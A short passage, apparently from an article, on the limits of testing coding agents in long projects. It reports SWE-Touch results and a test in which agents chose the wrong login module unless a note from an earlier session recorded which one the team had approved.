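Long projects are the hardest to test. Tan and colleagues also tried SWE-Touch on 50 longer tasks, whose known solutions averaged hundreds of changed lines, and found that conflicting edits still lowered scores. But each was a single task, and in a project that lasts for months, Maria's agent will often encounter work by agents whose sessions ended long ago. Muku tested a small part of this with two login modules that looked equally good. Only a note from an earlier session recorded which one the team had approved. Agents chose the wrong module every time without the note and never with it. The test used only one note, which was correct,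 but a real project would accumulate many, including some that are out of date or contradict each other.
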